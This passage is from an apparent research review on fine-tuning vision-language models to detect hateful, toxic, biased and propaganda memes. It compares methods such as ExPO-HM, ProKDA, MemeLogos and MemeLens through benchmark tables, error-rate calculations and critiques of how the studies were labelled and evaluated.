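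The last component is a reward based on how confident the model is in its label after writing its explanation. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible labels, measures the model's uncertainty. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A correct label earns the full bonus if the model gives it a probability of roughly 99% or more, and no bonus below about 89%. A wrong label earns a small penalty if the model is nearly certain, but a bonus if it is unsure.

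The table shows how scores on the Hateful Memes dataset changed as Mei and colleagues added each component to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first three columns are F1 scores out of 100, and the last is an AI judge's score out of 10 for how well the explanations match human ones.

| | Hateful or not | Kind of attack | Group attacked | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 |
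| + policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
| + detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| + confidence reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 |

The manual mostly helped the model identify the kind of attack, while the later components did more to improve the yes-or-no label. Asking the detailed questions first increased the average length of the yes-or-no responses from 28 tokens to 52.

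The choice of supervised training data made little difference at first but a large one after reinforcement learning. A model trained on yes-or-no labels scored 74.1, and one trained on the policy manual scored 74.3. After the full reinforcement stage, the first scored 73.5 and the second 81.1. The first did little better than a model that had skipped supervised training, which scored 73.3, apparently because learning only "yes" and "no" gave it nothing to reason with.

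With all its components, ExPO-HM beat the 75.0 that the same model reached after training on labels alone, so a model can explain first without losing accuracy. However, ExPO-HM also learned from the detailed labels, while the label-only baselines trained on the detailed and yes-or-no labels separately. Some of its lead may come from this extra information rather than from the explanations.

### ProKDA: background knowledge before judgment

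Xu and colleagues solve the same problem by keeping explanations and labels apart. Their method, ProKDA, dates from September 2026 and has three stages.

1. The model learns background knowledge. For each training meme, GPT-4o receives the correct label and the target of any attack, and writes one or two Wikipedia searches. It then uses the results to explain what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and how they work together. The VLM learns to reproduce this material along with the original annotation.
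2. The model learns to answer only "yes" or "no".
3. The model practises on borderline memes, those for which its more probable label falls below a set confidence (60% for the larger model and 80% for the smaller one). This stage uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Here, the pair is simply the correct label and the opposite one.

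ProKDA uses explanations as training data, and its model answers yes or no in the detection tests without explaining first. ExPO-HM instead has the model explain its reasoning before each answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on the Hateful Memes dataset.

| Stages | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Background only | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| Labels only | 72.2 | 75.6 |
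| Background, labels | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| Labels, borderline cases | 76.2 | 80.4 |
| All three | 80.2 | 83.5 |

Adding the background stage to label training improved the larger model by 6.3 points. When that model was also trained on borderline cases, the background stage added only 3.1 points, or 31 of the 1,000 test memes, so the gains from the two extra stages partly overlap. For the smaller model, the background stage added about 4 points with or without training on borderline cases.

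The Wikipedia knowledge itself may not have produced these gains, because the first stage also teaches the label and the target of the attack and gives the model additional passes through the training memes. A fairer test would train the model on explanations written without Wikipedia and keep everything else the same. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation, and human and AI judges strongly preferred the ones written with Wikipedia, but that comparison does not measure the effect on detection.

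ProKDA also does not look anything up when it judges a new meme. What it learned about the Holocaust from one meme can help it judge another, because hateful memes repeatedly refer to the same events and stereotypes. This knowledge would presumably help much less with MemeBench, where most references occur only once.

### More accurate, or only more plausible?

The explanations became more accurate, at least for hateful memes. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who check specific facts instead of rating prose. The model must name the target and its category, quote the words that refer to it, and mark where it appears in the picture. Supervised training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's label accuracy only from 73.8% to 77.8%, but the share of harmful memes with every part correct rose from 17.6% to 43.2%. With the full HarmTrace method, the share reached 52.5%. Some of this gain must come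 from learning the annotators' conventions, such as how much text to quote or how large a box to draw. But the model's score for naming the target also rose, from 46 to 61 out of 100. The test does not check the reasoning the model writes before these answers.

Xu and colleagues asked three students with experience of annotating hateful memes to rate free-text explanations from 1 to 5. The score for soundness (whether an explanation is logical and fits both the meme and a human reference) rose from 2.14 before training to 3.67 after. Readability rose only 0.32, from 4.47, so the model did more than learn to write fluently. The background stage produced most of the improvement in soundness.

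The results for ExPO-HM are more modest. Human raters gave its explanations an average of 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 1.6 for ordinary GRPO. A score of 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. The raters also judged that the label followed from the explanation in every case, up from 96%, but a label can follow from a false explanation. The confidence reward has the same weakness, since it measures how firmly the explanation settles the label, not whether the explanation is true.

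The problem appears in one of the paper's own success cases, a meme with the words "a group of men" on a picture of dogs. ExPO-HM correctly labels it hateful and mentions dehumanization, but also calls it an example of "speciesism", a prejudice against animals.

The AI judge's scores for ExPO-HM may also be inflated. The judge receives the model's label along with its explanation, so a better label may raise the score even if the explanation is no better. The 246 test memes come from the validation set that Mei and colleagues used to tune the confidence reward, which may also raise the scores slightly.

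Both Mei and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used human reference explanations that cover only hateful memes. Their explanation scores therefore don't measure how often a trained model produces a convincing but false reason to condemn a harmless meme. This is a serious gap because general-purpose models readily find hidden meanings that aren't there.

Many of the training explanations also come from another model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the explanations for HarmTrace, and Li and colleagues kept only those whose final answers matched the human annotations. GPT-4o wrote the explanations that Kmainasi and colleagues used, and GPT-4.1 wrote the private reasoning after receiving the correct label. People who checked 200 examples of the reasoning from each dataset gave it average scores above 4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the meme.

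A writer who already knows a meme's label will tend to find reasons for it, even when the label is wrong. Researchers who checked the Hateful Memes labels thought that many of them were wrong. A model trained on such explanations can learn to defend a wrong label persuasively. Li and colleagues matched the final answer to the annotation, but this would not catch the problem because the explanation and the annotation would contain the same mistake.

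## How much does fine-tuning improve the detection of toxic memes?

Fine-tuning usually improves detection by a lot. In nine comparisons of the same VLM on the same dataset, AUROC was 0.61 to 0.76 before fine-tuning and 0.78 to 0.92 after. But the gain depends heavily on the training method, and one study found almost no gain. Some of the improvement in other scores comes from models simply flagging more memes.

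### Counting misses and false alarms

Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MemeLogos*, compared general-purpose systems with systems trained for the task on MemeMind, their dataset of harmful and harmless memes. The dataset is unrelated to the search method of the same name described earlier. GPT-5.5, used as released, had a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 57.4%. ISSUES, a small classifier built on CLIP and trained on MemeMind, had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 74.8%.

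These percentages are easier to compare as numbers of mistakes. For every 100 toxic memes, GPT-5.5 catches 57.4 and misses 42.6. Its precision is 87.0%, so it flags 57.4 / 0.870 = 66.0 memes in total, and 8.6 of those are false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for other systems. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B are calculated from its accuracy and F1.

| | Misses per 100 toxic memes | False alarms per 100 toxic memes | Accuracy |
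|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-plus, untuned | 49 | 4 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.5, untuned | 43 | 9 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 39 | 23 | 73.2% |
| ISSUES, trained | 25 | 15 | 82.5% |
| MemeLogos, without training | 13 | 17 | 87.0% |
| MemeLogos, with training | 11 | 13 | 89.5% |

The scores imply that the test set has about 132 harmless memes for every 100 toxic ones, but toxic memes are much rarer on most platforms. If 1 meme in 100 were toxic, there would be 9,900 harmless memes for every 100 toxic ones. At the same error rates, GPT-5.5 would wrongly flag about 650 of those harmless memes, the trained version of MemeLogos about 1,000 and ISSUES about 1,150. A moderator with little time might prefer GPT-5.5 to ISSUES, despite the toxic memes that GPT-5.5 misses.

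### Rules drawn from labelled memes

MemeLogos gives Qwen3-VL-8B a library of 2,541 rules about what makes a meme harmful or harmless. To build the library, a larger model reads training memes that come with written reasoning. It breaks each meme into a visible cue, the meaning the cue takes on, the rhetorical device that connects them, the target, the consequence and the verdict. A program groups memes that use similar devices, then divides each group by the memes' other parts, including the verdict. The larger model writes one general rule for each resulting group. A rule for harmless memes needs at least three supporting memes, but a rule for harmful memes needs only one, so that the library covers rare kinds of harm.

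Qwen3-VL-8B first interprets a new meme without any rules. It then names the cue, device, target and consequence, which the system uses to retrieve the three best-matching harmful rules and the three best-matching harmless ones. The model compares its first interpretation with both sets before deciding whether the meme is harmful. For example, one meme jokingly connects an ambulance's right to break traffic rules with sexual consent. The model first interpreted this only as playful rule-breaking, but labelled the meme harmful after comparing it with a rule about jokes that make non-consensual behaviour seem normal.

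The comparison step is essential. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with ordinary retrieval, accuracy fell to 64.6%, below the 73.2% the model reached with no rules.

The basic version, described as "training-free", leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its rules come from labelled memes in MemeMind's training set, so it gets far more help than GPT-5.5. Those labelled memes account for most of the gain, from 73.2% to 87.0%. Retrieving similar training memes instead of using rules still gave 83.0%.

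The trained version adds supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to name the cue and the other search terms, and GRPO, which rewards correct verdicts. Together they raised accuracy by another 2.5 points, to 89.5%. This gain is a poor estimate of what fine-tuning can do by itself, because the rules had already given the model much of what it could learn from the training memes. Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B without the rules.

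The rules also work on PrideMM, a dataset of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. Using only rules from MemeMind and no training, MemeLogos reached 77.5% accuracy on PrideMM, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B alone and 78.1% for a VLM fine-tuned on PrideMM.

### Does training only lower the threshold?

GPT-5.5 misses many toxic memes but raises few false alarms. This could be because it recognizes toxic memes but has a high threshold for flagging them. If so, training would only make a model flag more memes, and a prompt telling it to flag borderline cases might have the same effect. The comparison with ISSUES cannot settle this, because ISSUES has fewer misses but more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

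Training MemeLogos reduced both kinds of mistake, from 13 misses to 11 and from 17 false alarms to 13. A lower threshold alone could not have done this, because it can only add flags and so cannot reduce false alarms. Compared with untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, the full system has less than a third of the misses and little more than half of the false alarms, so it must be better at telling toxic memes from harmless ones.

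AUROC tests the objection more directly because it depends only on how a model ranks memes. Suppose a model gives two toxic memes scores of 0.40 and 0.30 and two harmless ones 0.15 and 0.10, and flags anything above 0.50. It flags nothing, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is a perfect 1 because both toxic memes rank above both harmless ones. If training only added 0.25 to every score, accuracy would rise to 100% and AUROC would stay the same. A rise in AUROC therefore means the ranking has improved.

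*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROC for three VLMs before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on each dataset.

| | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.86 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.65 → 0.84 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.83 |

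AUROC rose in all nine cases, so better threshold setting doesn't explain the gains in general, though it explains part of them. Untuned LLaVA was only 48.6% accurate on HarMeme, a set of memes about Covid-19, although its AUROC of 0.71 was well above chance. Its threshold was badly set, and a better one would have raised its accuracy somewhat without any training.

All three VLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rank memes better before fine-tuning. A higher AUROC also doesn't prove that a model understands memes better in general. The model may have learned which topics the annotators of one dataset tend to find hateful.

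The same paper improved the ranking further with a second stage of training, which works on the vectors that represent whole memes. For each training meme, a program finds a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. If s₊ is the meme's similarity to the first and s₋ its similarity to the second, the loss is

L = −log[e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₋)]

The loss is 0.80 when the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, and it falls to 0.60 if training reverses them. This teaches the model to separate memes that look alike but differ in meaning, such as hateful memes and their benign confounders. With this stage and a slightly different first stage, Qwen2-VL-7B reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Hateful Memes and 0.90 on MAMI.

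### Stronger general-purpose models on HarMeme

Recent general-purpose models are much more capable than LLaVA-1.5, so they may no longer need training for this task. Sharma and Patil tested four of them on the 354 test memes of HarMeme and compared them with MemePIVOT, a small network they trained on frozen CLIP features. MemePIVOT matches words with patches of the image and combines this with a judgment of the whole meme.

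| | Accuracy | Published AUROC | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.778 | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.607 | 31% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.584 | 25% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.520 | about 19% | about 15% |
| MemePIVOT (trained) | 88.0% | 0.929 | about 88% | about 12% |

The AUROC column overstates MemePIVOT's lead over Claude because the untuned models had to answer with a single 0 or 1, while MemePIVOT gave graded scores. With only two possible answers, and ties counted as half, AUROC equals the average of the share of harmful memes caught and the share of harmless memes passed. For GPT-5.5, that is (31.5% + 90.0%) / 2 = 60.7%, which matches the published figure. MemePIVOT's AUROC instead measures how well it ranks harmful memes above harmless ones. The average of its two shares is about 88%, which puts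 it about 10 points ahead of Claude, rather than the 15 points in the AUROC column.

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's other scores, which are consistent with a test set of 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes. The paper itself does not report them, but they are more useful than its published AUROC for testing whether the choice of threshold explains the differences between models. MemePIVOT catches more harmful memes than Claude and flags fewer harmless ones, and no change to Claude's threshold could improve both. GPT-5.5 raises almost as many false alarms as MemePIVOT but catches about a third as many harmful memes. For a threshold to explain this, GPT-5.5 would have to catch over half of all the harmful memes in exchange for only a few more false alarms, which is very unlikely.

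Still, MemePIVOT had one advantage in this test. It could learn from labelled examples what HarMeme's annotators meant by harm, whereas the prompt defined it in one broad sentence, as content that causes or could cause harm to individuals, groups or society. A general-purpose model given the full annotation guidelines might do better.

Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee an advantage over a strong untuned model. Sharma and Patil fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on HarMeme, and it reached only 72.9%, well below untuned Claude. Mei and colleagues got 79.1% from the same model with ordinary fine-tuning and 88.2% with their two-stage method.

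There seem to be no published tests yet of how well GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5 detect toxic memes. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Kimi K2.6 by 17 points even though both were released in 2026, so the newest models may not have the same weaknesses as GPT-5.5.

### Learning where annotators draw the line

The threshold objection is harder to dismiss for Arabic memes. *AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 memes. The model detected 31.8% of the hateful memes as released, 45.4% with five similar labelled memes in the prompt, and 65.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA. Macro-F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.71 and then to 0.77.

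False alarms also rose. The accuracy figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless memes at first, 7% with the examples and 13% after fine-tuning. A lower threshold might have produced part of this change, but it is impossible to tell how much without AUROC.

Untuned proprietary models also missed many hateful memes in the same dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 45.7% of them, GPT-5 caught 28.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 10.4%. Kmainasi and colleagues examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's misses and found that it had read the dialect and recognized the template correctly, but had classified implied attacks on religious groups or women as humour or satire. Its false alarms were crude jokes that the annotators did not consider hateful. In both cases, the model identified what was in the meme but applied a different standard for hate than the annotators did. Training on labelled examples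 can teach it the annotators' standard.

Most studies compare an untuned proprietary model with a smaller trained one, so they cannot show how fine-tuning would affect the proprietary model. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) mentions an earlier study that fine-tuned the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it detected hateful Arabic memes better than the alternatives.

Trained systems also make many mistakes. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a detector, trained on Arabic memes, that missed 44 of 148 hateful memes (30%) and wrongly flagged 59 of 352 others (17%). When its developers repeated the training with identical settings, the threshold-tuning step selected a different version of the system, although all the versions scored within half a point of one another on the development data.

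### Labels that separate tone from content

If training teaches a model its annotators' standard, clearer labels should help. The Hateful Memes dataset has a single label, which can fail to separate rude memes from those that attack a group. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labeled 2,030 of its memes separately for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice or calls for segregation). The two often coincide, but 13% of the memes are uncivil without being intolerant, and 6% are intolerant but civil in tone.

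The old "hateful" label mostly tracks intolerance, and the two agree on 89% of memes. The exception is political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents, where only 35% of memes are labeled "hateful". A model trained on the old label will therefore tend to miss these memes.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned either on the labels for the task being tested (the old label for hatefulness, the new ones for the other two tasks) or on all the labels together.

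| | GPT-5.1, untuned | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, labels for the task | Qwen, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 68 | 77 | 82 |
| Uncivil | 74 | 56 | 77 | 82 |
| Intolerant | 81 | 58 | 76 | 81 |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.1 beat the Qwen model fine-tuned only on the old label. Qwen matched GPT-5.1 only when it was fine-tuned on all the labels. Training on all the labels helped LLaVA-1.6 less, raising its accuracy on hatefulness from 73% to 76%, which is still below GPT-5.1's.

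Training on the old label also made the models flag too few memes. Qwen wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless memes but missed 58% of hateful ones, and LLaVA missed 75%. GPT-5.1's errors were more balanced, with 22% false alarms and 17% misses. So training can make a model less useful to a moderator in this respect, even when its accuracy goes up. When trained on the new labels to detect intolerance, Qwen missed 36% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Detecting intolerance is a different task, so these figures do not show that the new labels would reduce misses on the old one.

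The new labels also have problems. The two expert annotators agreed well with each other (a kappa of almost 0.8), but each agreed much less with the third annotator, a trained non-expert (about 0.4). Herrmann and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, so the labels mostly reflect the experts' judgment.

### Tags that name the reference

Another kind of extra label identifies what a meme refers to. In *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called ToxicTags from 6,300 ImgFlip memes and the tags posted with them, such as "hitler" or "school shooting". Annotators labelled each meme as toxic or normal. The researchers then trained VLMs to write the tags and the label together. For one meme, the trained model wrote "911, jenga, twin towers", close to the original tags, while a general image tagger wrote only "building, city".

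Accuracy is misleading on this dataset because 851 of the 1,000 test memes are toxic. Flagging every meme as toxic would be 85.1% accurate, while the best system is 83.9% accurate. The best system does better on macro-F1, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.46 for flagging every meme.

That system is a version of Google's PaliGemma trained on both the tags and the labels. The tags made a large difference, since the same model reached only 0.61 when trained on labels alone. Adding tags improved LLaVA less, from 0.62 to 0.67. With labels alone, neither model did better than GPT-4o, a stronger model that scored 0.63 when given four labelled examples with tags similar to those of the test meme.

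The gain from tags is plausible given the problem of missing references described in earlier sections. The tag "twin towers" gives the model information about why a picture of wooden blocks is offensive, which the label "toxic" does not. The tags may also help by reducing the risk that the model memorizes the labels.

### Adding harmless versions of hateful memes

Researchers can also add memes to the training data instead of labels. A model trained on the Hateful Memes dataset may learn to associate a picture of a Muslim or a Black person with hate, because such pictures often appear under hateful captions. Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, tried to weaken this association with 2,479 new harmless memes, which resemble benign confounders. They selected hateful memes with an innocent picture. For each one, they had GPT-4o mini write a neutral caption and Gemini 2.0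 Flash generate a new meme with a similar background.

The table gives weighted F1 out of 100. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| | Untuned | Trained on original memes | Trained with new memes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM (2B) | 43.6 | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 63.8 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.3 |

Adding the new memes to the training set raised all three scores by two or three points, little more than the margin of error. The larger size of the training set may explain some of that gain. The new memes also varied in quality. In a sample of 200, seven had no caption, and others lost an important detail, such as the disability of the person in the original picture.

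Fine-tuning hardly helped the two Qwen models, and untuned Qwen2.5-VL did better than either of its fine-tuned versions. Finer-grained labels did not help either. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the training memes for hatefulness from 0 to 9, then trained another VLM, InternVL2, on these ratings. Its F1 was 63.1, compared with 67.3 after training on yes-or-no labels.

These results look very different from those of Mei, Chen and colleagues, who also used Qwen2-VL-7B and the same dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 63.2% to 78.6% in their tests, but only from 69.8% to 70.8% in those of Singh and colleagues. The two teams may not have tested on exactly the same memes, but that is unlikely to explain such different gains. Singh and colleagues started from a higher untuned score and ended with a much lower trained one, so differences in prompting and in training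 method probably both contributed.

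## Does fine-tuning help models recognise bias and propaganda in memes?

Fine-tuning clearly helps a model decide whether a meme contains a given kind of bias, such as a sexist stereotype. It also helps with propaganda, although the best of the trained models in one Arabic study still missed more than half of it. The labels behind these results mostly record whether a meme is biased, and rarely against whom or from which side.

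### Targets, stereotypes, viewpoints and slant

Bollici and colleagues analyse a cartoon in which two figures argue about climate change. A white figure asks historical questions that a grey figure cannot answer, and the grey figure gets frustrated. The grey figure is a template for people who supposedly repeat opinions without thinking.

The meme targets climate activists and stereotypes them as unthinking. It takes the viewpoint of people who deny climate change and presents them as the sensible "us", so its political slant is against climate action. Swapping the two figures' words would reverse the bias without changing the drawings, so a model can't identify the bias from the template alone.

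Propaganda also has a purpose. A prompt on the release page for *MemeLens-VLM*, a model from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), gives a working definition of propaganda as biased or misleading narratives intended to affect people's political or ideological views.

### MemeLens: 38 datasets, one model

In *MemeLens* (January 2026), the broadest test of fine-tuning for these judgments, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues pooled 38 public datasets covering 20 tasks and nine languages. They dropped about 92,000 images without text, leaving roughly 178,000 training examples and 40,000 test examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA, first on labels alone and then on labels followed by explanations.

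The table gives macro-F1 for five groups of tasks. The middle column shows scores for classifiers that the researchers trained from the same Qwen model, one for each dataset.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | Separate classifiers | MemeLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (hate, abuse, offence) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Social bias | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Information and intent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Misinformation | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
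| Humour and sarcasm | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The 0.63 for humour and sarcasm is probably a mistake. In the paper's detailed results, MemeLens averages 0.46 on the four datasets that seem to make up this group, about the same as the separate classifiers. The detailed results for the other four groups match the table to within 0.03. If 0.46 is correct, training raised the score for humour and sarcasm by 16 points instead of 33.

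In Memotion, one of those four datasets, the task is to assign each meme one of four grades of sarcasm. MemeLens has an accuracy of 50.1% and a macro-F1 of 0.167 on it, the same scores a program would get by always choosing the most common grade. Untuned models had the same trouble with sarcasm in Memotion, and training on thousands of labelled examples evidently did not fix it.

Across all 38 datasets, MemeLens's macro-F1 rose from 0.482 before fine-tuning to 0.625 after. GPT-4.1, a larger proprietary model, reached 0.533 without fine-tuning. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so this comparison is weak evidence of how MemeLens would perform against a current one.

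### What the group scores measure

The names of the test groups are broader than what the tests cover. All seven tests of social bias come from two datasets about misogyny, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.77 applies only to prejudice against women. A model could do well on these tests and still miss stereotypes about nationality or age. After training, the model scored 0.85 for detecting misogyny in MAMI, 0.81 for violence against women, 0.80 for objectification, 0.74 for stereotypes and 0.72 for shaming.

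The misinformation group has three tests: whether a Romanian meme contains a faked image, whether a Romanian meme is political, and whether an Arabic meme is propaganda. Each Romanian test has only 93 memes. None requires the model to decide whether a claim is false, and a meme can count as political whichever side it supports.

Shahroor and colleagues also put most of the tasks into yes-or-no form, and 25 of the 38 datasets have only two labels. This made it practical to train one model on all of them, but it removed much of the detail. For stereotypes, the only labels are "stereotype" and "not-stereotype", so the model never has to identify which stereotype a meme uses. For targets, QCRI lists five possible answers (individual, community, organization, society and none), so a meme attacking Muslims and one attacking nurses could both be labelled "community".

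Even with these broad answers, MemeLens reached a macro-F1 of only 0.42 on targets in Covid-19 memes and 0.49 on those in memes about US politics. Training can teach a model to be more specific, as HarmTrace and ExPO-HM showed for hateful memes, but only if the labels name the targeted group.

### Training together or separately

The separate classifiers averaged 0.580, so about two-thirds of the gain over the untuned model came from training on each task. Training on everything together added another 4.5 points. Some of this further gain may reflect a weak comparison, since the classifiers used different training settings and at least one learned nothing useful. On 150 test memes about Islam, that classifier had an accuracy of 51% and a macro-F1 of 0.34, the same scores it would get by giving every meme the same label. Its failure alone accounts for about a fifth of the 4.5 points.

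Shahroor and colleagues report that the separate classifiers did better in three languages.

| | Separate classifiers | MemeLens |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Only the Arabic result looks meaningful. The Hindi test has just 61 memes, and both systems labelled about 46 of them correctly. The Russian scores differ by less than one point. The Arabic test has 1,627 memes, and most of the gap comes from a dataset of hateful memes. The classifier scored 0.65 on that dataset and MemeLens scored 0.55. Their scores on Arabic propaganda were almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.68.

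Pooling seems to help most when a language has very few memes. The separate Spanish classifier, trained on only 209 memes, scored 0.60, while MemeLens scored 0.80. The Spanish test set is also small, at 61 memes, but the two systems differ by about 11 correct answers. The Arabic classifiers had thousands of training memes and had less to gain from other languages.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the Hateful Memes dataset alone and then tested it on the whole collection. Its macro-F1 was 0.495, hardly better than the 0.482 it scored without fine-tuning. Shahroor and colleagues conclude that a model trained on one dataset over-specializes.

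That interpretation is reasonable, but the test result also fits a simpler one. Nothing in the Hateful Memes dataset would teach a model to grade humour or spot a faked image, so there was little reason to expect improvement on those tasks. The published score is also an average, which could hide gains on hate and losses elsewhere. MemeLens was trained on every dataset in the test, so its score of 0.62 in this comparison doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one.

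### Propaganda in Arabic memes

The June 2026 study of reinforcement learning by Kmainasi and colleagues uses ArMeme, the Arabic dataset that MemeLens also uses, but keeps all four of its labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. Of the 1,134 test images, 275 are labelled "propaganda" and 746 "not propaganda". A program that always answered "not propaganda" would be right 65.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.20.

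| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, untuned, with step-by-step prompt | 64.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 69.7% | 0.35 |
| Best text-only classifier | 71.5% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, supervised training | 70.3% | 0.54 |
| The same model, then reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 0.60 |
| The same model, then training on its own majority answers | 72.8% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B classifier | 74.8% | 0.60 |

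Training helps, since no untuned model exceeded 0.39. Adding reinforcement learning (the group-relative method described earlier) to supervised training raised the score by about six points. But a plain classifier that writes no explanation reached the same macro-F1 with higher accuracy. The more elaborate method's main advantage is therefore that it gives a moderator a reason along with the label.

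The final model still identified only 115 of the 275 propaganda memes (41.8%). Its macro-F1 is respectable partly because it also averages in the "not a meme" and "other" classes, where recall was above 50%.

The good result for text alone suggests that much of the evidence for propaganda is in the words. The best image-only classifier scored 0.40. The dataset may partly explain this, because annotators can recognize a slogan as propaganda more easily than a flattering photograph of a leader.

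Kmainasi and colleagues also tried more detailed labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each marked which of 23 propaganda techniques a meme used, and Gemini 3 Pro merged their answers. Adding these labels to supervised training raised macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.51. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained with the labels scored 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 of the model trained without them.

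The boundary between propaganda and an ordinary joke is also uncertain. One ArMeme image, labelled "not propaganda", contrasts a private school, where parents must buy notebooks, books and even pens for the teacher, with a state school, where books are optional. In another, a young man in an American-flag headscarf tells his father on the phone that he is officially coming, and the father wishes him a safe journey. This one is labelled "propaganda" because it supposedly manipulates family feeling and cultural identity. Before the last stage of training, the model described the second meme as lighthearted and not manipulative, which counted as an error, though many readers would probably agree with the model.

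### Identities, viewpoints and roles

IRON-Meme, the benchmark of political memes from the first section, dates from October 2026 and covers the more specific questions that MemeLens leaves out. A model must choose a meme's social identities from a list of about 38, then assign each a viewpoint and one or more of nine roles. Together, the answers come close to describing a meme's politics, since a meme that treats Republicans as "us" and Democrats as "them" has an obvious slant.

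Bollici and colleagues tested nine models without fine-tuning them. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for four of the models. "Guessing" means choosing labels at random in proportion to how common they are.

| | Identities | Viewpoints | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 11 | 65 | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 36 | 77 | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 43 | 78 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 93 | 58 |
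| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52 | 93 | 64 |

The two large models can usually identify whose side a meme is on once they have the correct groups, but identifying the groups is harder. Gemini found 74% of the correct identity labels on average, but only 46% of the labels it gave were correct. This over-labelling resembles the earlier finding that models report figurative meaning where there is none.

Some mistakes confuse the two sides of a conflict. In 190 cases across the nine models, the annotators' label was "women" but a model answered "misogynist/male supremacist". The models had apparently named the outlook behind the meme instead of the group it attacks. A model that makes this mistake has understood much of the meme, but it would still give a moderator the wrong answer about whom the meme harms.

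These scores are somewhat inflated because each prompt included the correct answers to the earlier questions. When Gemini had to use its own earlier answers instead, on 214 memes, it scored 51 for roles, while five untrained people scored 37 on the same memes. Three trained students labelled the memes using a long codebook, and Gemini's prompt defined every role. So the test partly measures how well someone applies those definitions, and Gemini's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it is better at reading political memes.

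Gemini's macro-F1 for assigning roles fell from 65.2 to 61.9 when the researchers gave it the Know Your Meme description of each meme's template, which they had expected to help. In one meme, Batman slaps Robin while correcting a mistake about ocean currents. The annotators labelled the climate activist a sage, and so did Gemini at first. When given a description of the template as Batman slapping Robin in mid-conversation, it changed its answer to fool and loser.

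This drop does not necessarily contradict the evidence that background knowledge helps models understand memes, because these descriptions mostly cover where a template came from, while the notes in MemeCULT-1K were about the individual meme. Gemini's training data probably already covered many of the templates, so the descriptions added little and could cause errors when a poster used a template in an unusual way. The drop is also small and comes from a single model.

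Bollici and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much it would help with these questions. But Gemini scored 22 points higher than the small Qwen model on roles, so a stronger general-purpose model can do much better without fine-tuning.

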